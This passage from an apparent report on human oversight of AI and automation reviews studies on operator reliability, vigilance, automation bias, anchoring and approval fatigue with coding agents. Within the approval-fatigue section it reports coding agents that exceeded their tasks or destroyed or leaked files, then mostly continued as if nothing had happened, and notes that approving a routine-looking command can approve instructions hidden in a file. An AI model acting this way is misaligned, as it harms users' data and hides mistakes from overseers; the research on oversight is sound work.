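HSE has rejected claims of this kind in the process industry. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains that HSE does not accept credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and display, or who has other demands on their time. Under the second rule, a picker who is supposed to monitor the robots while she fills orders would earn no credit.

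The value of independence between a person and an AI depends on how they work together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%. If both inspect everything and their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of hazards, and together find 94%. If the AI misses everything the person misses, they find 80% together, so the AI adds nothing. If the person checks only what the AI flags, and recognises 80% of the real hazards among those, they find 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, which is less than the person would find alone.

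*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simulation of errors in US food aid. When reviewers saw only the cases that an AI had flagged and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors. When reviewers also checked unflagged cases, 24 met it, even when the reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors. The simulation concerns money, not injuries, but a safety manager who reads only AI alerts would likewise miss hazards that the AI doesn't flag.

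### Should people get any credit?

Some safety engineers would give operators no credit for reducing risk. Their reason, according to an abstract from the *5th Latin American Conference on Process Safety*, is that human behaviour is inherently unreliable. The abstract adds that an operator's response to an alarm should never be the last line of defence. Chambers does not refuse all credit, but he has seen companies make optimistic claims about their operators, sometimes from a desk and without enough information about how the operators do the job. He also warns that engineers can become so absorbed in estimating human reliability that they don't look for barriers against the errors they have identified.

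Bridges and colleagues reply that instruments also fail, and that a person, unlike most instruments, can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. They also argue that a company can measure whether its operators are good enough. At plants in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. Operators passed all 98 reported drills, which covered 12 different alarms. Average response times ranged from about two to seven minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

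This is good evidence that trained operators can carry out a response they have learned. With 98 passes and no failures across all the alarms, a true failure rate above about 3% is unlikely. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate to allow for the stress of a real emergency, and even 6% is below the 10% that LOPA allows. The evidence for a single alarm is much weaker, because some alarms had only five drills. An operator who fails one time in ten would still pass five in a row 59% of the time. The companies therefore have to assume that responses to different alarms are similar enough to pool, which may be reasonable within one control room.

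The larger weakness is that the card told the operator about the alarm, so, as Bridges and colleagues acknowledge, the drills didn't test whether the operator would have noticed it. Yet according to Chemical Engineering Progress, most failures in responding to alarms come from errors in detection and diagnosis. Operators much less often know what to do and then turn the wrong valve. The drills therefore provide strong evidence about the last two steps of the formula but little about the first.

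Practitioners are right that giving overseers no credit ignores useful protection where it has been tested. It is safer to assume that an untested overseer adds no protection, and employers have little excuse for not testing. Bridges and Clark calculate the time needed at a plant with 20 operators and 130 critical alarms. Testing every operator on every alarm once a year takes 2,600 tests of ten minutes each, or about 22 hours per operator, roughly 1% of their working time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the same choice under the EU's AI Act, between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take more resources. A realistic test of a person overseeing AI would include whether they notice errors, for example by planting known errors among real cases.

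An engineered safeguard may also be cheaper than this testing. Bridges and colleagues list the captive key, a lock that holds a key until, for example, a door is shut, so that nobody can start the next step too early. They give it a failure probability of 0.01, a tenth of the operator's, and a cost of $500 to $1,000.

### False alarms

The catch rate leaves out false alarms, which can far outnumber true ones even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a warehouse's camera system makes 10,000 observations, of which 10 show a real hazard. The system detects 90% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless observations. That gives 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so about one alert in 23 is real. If the overseer spends two minutes on each of the 209 alerts, finding the nine hazards takes about seven hours.

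A camera that caught all ten hazards would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, to 10 of about 210. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it far more, to 9 of about 29.

Chemical Engineering Progress reports that operators stop relying on a system when its false-alarm rate reaches 25%. If that rate means the share of alarms that are false, the warehouse camera is far above the threshold at 96%, although its vendor could truthfully advertise a rate of 2% under a different definition. According to the article, responding slowly to such a system is rational because each response takes time away from other work. Training or discipline is unlikely to change this behaviour, so the remedy is to remove the false alarms.

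### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Setting the camera to require stronger evidence before it raises the alarm reduces false alarms, but it also makes the camera miss more hazards. Signal detection theory separates two factors that determine this trade-off. *Sensitivity* is how well a person or machine can tell a hazard from a harmless scene. The *decision threshold*, or criterion, is how much evidence they need before they raise the alarm. Two overseers may be equally good at recognising danger, yet one may stop the robots ten times as often because she acts on weaker evidence.

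*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

*H* is the share of real hazards that set off an alarm, *FA* is the share of harmless scenes that do, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts each share into a distance along a bell curve. A higher *d′* means better sensitivity, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to raise the alarm. For the warehouse camera, *d′* is about 3.3 and *c* about 0.4. With the same sensitivity and a different threshold, the camera would perform like this:

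| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hazards detected, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 9.8 | 999 | 1% |
| As in the example | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| High | 0.2% | 6.8 | 20 | 25% |

With the high threshold, the overseer has only about 27 alerts to check, but the camera misses three hazards in ten instead of one in ten. To reduce misses and false alarms at once, the employer has to raise sensitivity, for example with better lighting or a second camera at another angle.

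The best threshold depends on how rare hazards are and on what each mistake costs. In the textbook version, which ignores any extra benefit from being right, one should raise the alarm when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a hazard as from a harmless scene, where

$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{hazard})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

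In the warehouse, harmless scenes outnumber hazards 999 to 1, which pushes the threshold up. If missing a hazard is 10,000 times as bad as stopping a robot for nothing, β falls to about 0.1, and stopping the robot is worthwhile even when the scene looks ten times as typical of a harmless moment as of a hazard. For injuries, this favours a low threshold. But the calculation treats every alarm separately, so it omits how a thousand false alarms make the overseer less willing to check the next one.

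Overseers also have their own thresholds, which *Chemical Engineering Progress* notes operators typically base on past experience. An overseer who has checked 200 empty aisles will probably want more evidence before checking another. One who stops every robot can catch nearly every error without being able to tell errors from normal behavior, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors in a test and scoring people on both. In a warehouse, a fair test would include robots that behave oddly for a good reason, such as taking a detour around a spill.

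## Whether the overseer notices the error

Noticing an error is the first of the overseer's four steps, so the catch rate can't be higher than the share of errors the overseer notices. People miss errors when a watch lasts too long, when a system is right so often that they stop checking it, and when it requests approval so often that they approve by habit. Psychologists have studied long watches since the Second World War. Much of the newest evidence comes from people who oversee software agents, and only some of it applies to warehouses and plants.

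### Long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the job in a laboratory. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Mackworth published the experiment in 1948, and his findings led the air force to shorten its radar shifts.

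Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the *vigilance decrement*. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists reports of it from air traffic control, power transmission, nuclear plants, security cameras and baggage screening. The decrement occurs even when people can go back and correct their answers. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, the demands of the task affect how soon the decline begins and how far it goes, so half an hour isn't a universal limit.

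An employer who tests an overseer for ten minutes at the start of a watch will measure her at her best. A break every two hours may come too late, since most of the decline in Mackworth's experiment happened in the first half hour.

A busier scene than Mackworth's clock, such as a warehouse with ten robots, doesn't necessarily help an overseer stay vigilant. In a driving simulator, people monitoring a partly automated car for hazards got worse over a 40-minute drive, and they detected fewer hazards when the monitoring was more demanding. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, rare critical events and poor displays also contribute to the decline. Drivers whose vigilance has declined are prone to distraction and drowsiness, and are likely to do something other than watch the road.

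Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* divides the theories into two families. In "underload" theories, watching is so monotonous that attention drifts elsewhere. In "overload" theories, watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. Early underload theories were based on falling arousal and couldn't explain why people find such a dull job tiring and stressful. Later ones, based on mind-wandering, explain this better. The disagreement matters because a second task might help a bored overseer but would make an overloaded one perform worse. The driving experiment fits the overload account better, since extra demands made people miss more.

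Hemmerich and colleagues also discuss three possible causes of the decline. Late in a shift, an overseer may lose sensitivity, raise her decision threshold, or have *lapses*, moments when her attention leaves the task altogether. One group of researchers found that all three contributed to the decline, but later studies with the same method found reliable effects only for the threshold and the lapses. If those studies are right, a tired overseer can still tell a misbehaving robot from a normal one when she looks at it, but she looks away more often or hesitates over something she would have acted on an hour earlier.

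### Reliable systems and rare errors

People can also stop checking long before they are tired. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the person had to catch it. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between higher and lower for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than the others.

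Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. *Automation complacency* means reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. Checking less is often a sensible use of time, although the word "complacency" suggests laziness. Someone who has to steer, manage fuel and watch gauges will naturally neglect whichever task seems to need the least attention. But a system can work without intervention for months and then fail in a way that kills someone.

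When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This supports the British safety regulator's refusal to credit operators who have other demands on their time, such as a picker with orders to fill. Taking away the picker's other work would only partly solve the problem, because her employer would also have to guard against the monotony of a long watch.

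Complacency doesn't appear in every experiment. In a simulated air traffic control task, a computer aid helped people detect aircraft on conflicting courses but occasionally failed to flag a conflict. People using the aid missed no more of those conflicts than people working without it, although the researchers had expected them to miss more. How complacent people become seems to depend on what else the job involves.

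Rare errors are also harder to notice because people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did.

Overseers therefore tend to catch a smaller share of errors as an AI system improves. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and 100 of them are wrong. At the miss rates from the baggage experiment, 16 errors would get past the overseer. If the vendor cut the errors to just under 10, about three would get past. Workers would be much safer, but the errors reaching them would fall only about fivefold while the AI's errors fell tenfold, because the overseer's catch rate would drop from 84% to 70%.

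These numbers come from pictures of luggage and can't be applied directly to robots, but they are a reason for employers to be careful about how they test overseers. Overseers who catch 70% of errors at work might catch 93% in a test where half the cases contain an error. A warehouse robot's dangerous errors may also be far rarer than one in a hundred, and the experiment gives no separate figure for targets that rare.

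### Checking without noticing

Programming is a convenient setting for measuring whether people notice errors, because researchers can plant a mistake in a program and see whether anyone finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks with a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and changes programs by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a *silent defect*, which broke a written requirement but passed the check. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

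The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. After each task, they rated how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. An employer would therefore learn very little by asking an overseer whether she is sure.

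Most of the programmers who missed a defect had checked the code in some way. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the mistake at once, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

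| What the programmer did | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

Programmers failed most often at noticing the defect. Their targeted checks produced evidence of it in 35 of 71 cases (49%). They understood the evidence in 30 of those 35 cases (86%) and fixed the code in 26 of those 30 (87%). Training them to repair code faster would have made little difference, because their checks missed about half of the defects.

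Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to an AI agent were not measurably better at finding its mistakes, so an employer choosing an overseer should probably value knowledge of the job over experience with AI agents.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for outward signs of good oversight, using smart glasses that tracked the eyes, a watch that measured heart activity, and a log of every keystroke. Neither the eye movements nor the heart measurements reliably distinguished programmers who found a defect from those who missed it. Time was the clearest sign, with programmers spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into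 the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures diligence by counting clicks could therefore easily give higher scores to less careful overseers.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since someone who always claims to be thorough isn't necessarily more thorough than a modest colleague.

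In the same experiment, a visible failure seemed to make programmers suspicious, and a single success seemed to reassure them again. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Overall, programmers fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already met a visible failure in that round.

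Seeing their own misses may have had a larger effect on the programmers. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in that round, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the next. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. One participant had been sure that all three solutions were right, and began to suspect a trap when one turned out to be wrong. Practice from the first round could also explain part of the improvement.

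These results come from a small laboratory experiment with short tasks and planted defects, so 39% is not a general catch rate for people who oversee AI. People might catch more mistakes in real work, since one participant admitted to trying less hard on tasks that felt unimportant. They might also catch fewer, because rarer mistakes are easier to miss. Two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained some kind of mistake, which is far more than most people would tolerate from software they use every day.

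### Approving requests by habit

An overseer in the loop at least knows when to pay attention, because the system requests approval. Researchers call it *approval fatigue* when overseers get so many requests that they start approving them without checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 93% for the share of permission requests that users approve in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

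A perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were harmless, so that 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The useful number is the share of harmful requests that users approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or that had a weakness which could let this happen. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user could have reviewed the agent's actions but had allowed it to act without asking. Many people do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in one session.

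In 31 cases, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any instruction hidden in that file. A careful reader could approve it as easily as a tired one. The remedy is for the request to describe the action's effect, as some redesigned approval prompts do.

The reports also show why an overseer can't wait for the agent to admit a mistake. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Users usually noticed the damage immediately, but 40% of the cases with a known outcome still involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

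People write public reports when something goes wrong, and hardly ever when they reject a bad request, so 105 cases out of 290 can't be taken as the rate at which human review fails. The technical safeguards around the agents also contributed to 218 of the reports, about twice as many as the users' review did.

An experiment can also count the requests that people reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the others to the person. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"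 for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Requests per person | Unwanted actions approved when asked | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| AI model screens first | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

The rules gave the least protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. The assistant carried out 148 unwanted actions in this group. Users had approved 133 of them, and the other 15 went ahead under "allow" rules. Participants in all three groups felt that they had a lot of control.

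Fatigue is not an obvious explanation, because the group with the most requests approved the smallest share of unwanted actions and a whole session took only about 11 minutes. People who had written their own rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. The approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people in the third group saw only the requests their own rules sent to them.

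"Unwanted" can also mislead, because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task. In the third group, all 31 people who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and many may have thought it was a good idea. A stronger sign of poor checking is that people in this group approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. But nobody could lose money or data in this simulation, and people might read more carefully when the bank account is their own.

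### How developers oversee agents at work

Professional developers are affected by the consequences of what they approve. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents for their jobs. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it while it worked, and when they did, they tended to glance at its notes or notice indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

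This is partly because the developers gave the agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check afterwards. But they also took shortcuts in those checks. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, skimmed its work for anything odd, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the code with silent defects had all passed its tests.

Developers also trusted the agent most when they knew the subject least. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. He had done the checking a rule would require, but he had little basis for recognising a mistake. By contrast, another developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked.

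Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. This is reasonable for a throwaway prototype but a poor defence where a missed error could injure someone. If an overseer can't keep up without shortcuts there, the employer should slow the system down or add another safeguard. The interviews may also describe unusually good conditions. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had plenty of resources.

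Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and only tested whether it ran.

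Still, about 77% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Saving attention for risky requests is a good strategy as long as the risk is visible, but it fails when a dangerous request looks ordinary, as `python3 setup.py` can.

Survey respondents described more active oversight than the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and respondents could choose both answers. These figures are self-reported, and programmers in one experiment were confident about most of the defects they missed, so it seems wise to treat the 48% who said they read carefully as an upper estimate.

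### From software to plants and warehouses

The findings on long watches carry over best, because researchers have reported the vigilance decrement in control rooms and nuclear plants as well as in laboratories. A person who watches robots on a screen does much the same work as a radar operator. The size of the decline will differ from site to site, but an employer who assumes there is none would need evidence.

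People overseeing warehouse robots probably approve requests out of habit too, though the measured percentages don't apply to them. In Yan's experiment, people who had to review every action spent about eight seconds on each request and still let through two in five of the unwanted ones. An overseer of ten robots may have only three seconds, but she has training and may only need to look at a picture. A picker standing in an aisle is easier to recognise than a missing refund in a page of code, if the picture shows the right aisle and she looks at it.

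The programmers could also stop, run the code again and try another test, and those who fixed a silent defect took almost 11 minutes on average. A person overseeing a moving robot does not have that long, and often cannot look a second time.

Plants have an advantage in their alarms, which make silent failures noticeable. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* readily identified the faulty code when a failed check drew attention to it. Similarly, the plant operators in the alarm drills did well once a card had named the alarm. People seem fairly good at responding to a problem that something else has detected, but much worse at finding one in a system that appears to be working. An independent sensor that sounds an alarm when a person enters the aisle may therefore improve the overseer's chance of noticing an error more than closer attention would.

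Desk-based safety work is the closest match to the software experiments. When an AI agent drafts an inspection schedule, a risk assessment or a rota, the safety manager receives a finished document that looks plausible and has probably passed some automatic checks. Rereading a schedule may not reveal the forklifts that the agent left out, just as rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the missing refunds. The manager has to think of that specific error and check the schedule against a separate list of every forklift on the site.

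## Whether the overseer judges the error correctly

An overseer who has the AI's output still has to decide whether it is wrong. This looked like the easier step in the programming experiment, where people who produced evidence of a silent defect usually understood it. But their evidence was a program giving a visibly wrong answer. Many overseers have no such proof, only the AI's opinion and their own, and some of them follow the AI when it is wrong or reject it when it is right.

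### A wrong mark from a machine or a colleague

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a marking error that was easy to check. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was either too harsh (four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8) or too lenient (only one was correct, so it deserved 2). About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI had. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

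The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

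For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for subject, county, age, experience and other differences between the two groups. It estimates the effect at 0.302 points, which is 22% of the colleague group's average of 1.386. With fewer adjustments, the estimate is 0.264 points. Since the labels were assigned at random, the adjustments shouldn't matter much, but the full set makes the estimate half again as large as the raw difference. It seems safer to put the effect between 14% and 22%.

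The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers compared the two effects directly, they found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

The teachers' other mistake, staying too close to the mark they were shown, was larger and had little to do with AI. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, and with every answer already marked for them, their marks were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, nearly half the original error. When a colleague's mark was lenient, about two-thirds of the error remained. Psychologists call this pull toward a suggested number *anchoring*. An overseer who sees the AI's answer before forming her own is exposed to anchoring whether or not she trusts AI.

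Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred more to a harsh AI because a strict mark made the AI seem competent and accountable. This explanation is shaky because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences between groups could be due to chance.

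In algorithmic management, harsh errors are the main concern because a worker whose rating is too low can lose shifts or a job. A manager who reviews such a rating is in a similar position to the teachers, but she usually has no list of which tasks the worker did properly. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely on the AI more or think harder for themselves.

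### Errors that take knowledge to recognise

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Each screen showed a table from a report and one value, such as a company's emissions from business travel and commuting in 2020. Participants had to say whether the value was correct, using rules shown at the bottom of every screen.

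People caught 82% of the errors where the AI got a digit wrong, and about 77% of those where it took a real number from the wrong row or column. They caught 31% of the errors that they could see only if they understood the rules. Not knowing the rules also led people to reject correct work. About 79% marked one of the AI's values wrong, although it was correct for a technical reason involving two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

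In a single session, the same group of people accepted most of the errors they didn't understand and rejected a correct value they didn't understand. Telling them to trust the AI less would have helped them reject the errors, but it would also have made them more likely to reject correct values.

Overseers at work face both easy and hard judgements, and someone who is very good at the easy ones may be poor at the hard ones. Recognising a person in a clear video image is easy, like spotting a wrong digit, because the overseer can see the answer. Deciding whether ventilation fans are running at full power because of a leak or a software fault is harder, more like applying the emissions rules.

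Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error, while the others only had to flag it. Those who had to type flagged fewer values, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (68% against 66%). In signal detection theory, this means typing raised their decision threshold but had little effect on their sensitivity. An employer who makes an overseer fill in a form each time she stops a robot can likewise expect fewer needless stops and more missed dangers.

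Attitudes had a larger effect. Some of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. The more sceptical ones flagged more values, so they caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Overall, they were more accurate. However, four of the seven scored values were wrong, which favoured suspicion. With an AI that is right 99 times out of 100, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

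A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did starting with three right or three wrong values in a row. People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. In the programming experiment, time was the best outward sign of a successful check, but more time does little to help someone who doesn't know what would count as a mistake.

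### Labels that seem to confirm themselves

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians get better at judging an AI system as they see how patients fare. It asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious drug. According to an AI, half the patients were highly sensitive to the drug and half were not. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they didn't. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

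Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at about 70 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

The physicians made the labels look true by following them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. Anyone who compared total recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, and even then she could be misled by chance. If she treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, their recovery rates would differ by at least 14 percentage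 points about a third of the time.

That partly excuses the mistakes in the first experiment, but those in the second are harder to excuse. Another 118 physicians did the same task with a drug that had no effect, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 when the correct rating was zero.

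Vinas and colleagues are cautious about applying their findings to real medicine. The patients had no medical history, and nobody told the physicians whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Many doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is sensible if the classification is well tested. No group received the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments can't show that physicians trust an AI's labels more than a colleague's.

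Safety records could mislead a manager in the same way. Suppose software rates half of a warehouse's forklifts as low risk, and the manager inspects those half as often as the others. She will find fewer faults in them even if the ratings are random, and after a year her records will make the ratings seem accurate. She can find out whether they are only by inspecting some of the "low-risk" forklifts as often as the others.

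### Wrong advice in medical imaging

The best-known figures on wrong AI advice come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews alongside later work. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience categorised about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists categorised 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

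The fall from 80% doesn't isolate the harm of wrong advice, because the correct suggestions may have raised the starting figure. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that real systems make far fewer errors. But because of the prevalence effect, radiologists who see one wrong suggestion in several hundred might resist it less often than those who saw 12 in 40.

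Later experiments consistently found that inexperienced people are easily misled, but their findings about experts conflict. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists received written breast-imaging reports with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, which was sometimes badly wrong.

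| Task | Correct without the wrong advice → with it, least experienced | The same, most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2023 | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| Aneurysm scans | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Breast-imaging reports | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |

(The starting figure is for readings without AI in the aneurysm experiment, and for readings with correct advice in the other two.)

The groups were small, with ten trainees at each level in the experiment on reports and even fewer readers per level in the one on aneurysms, but the drops among beginners were large in both. When the AI wrongly gave a cancer a low risk, early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when its estimate was correct. An employer who assigns AI oversight to the newest member of staff is probably choosing the person most easily swayed by wrong advice.

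Experience seems to protect people better against false findings than against missed ones. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports similar findings from a study in which experienced radiologists rejected the AI's false alarms but tended to overlook cancers that the AI had missed. An expert can examine and dismiss a spot that the AI has wrongly marked, but a missed finding gives her no particular spot to check. So when a robot's software fails to detect a picker, a veteran overseer may be little safer than a new one.

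Sánchez also mentions an experiment in which researchers gave physicians wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy about equally in both groups. The Greek teachers also left much of a colleague's error in place. Together, these results suggest that people are bad at resisting wrong advice in general, and that the AI label makes it slightly harder to resist in some situations and makes no difference in others. Knowing about AI doesn't fully protect people. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received wrong advice still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't.

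### When experts ignore correct advice

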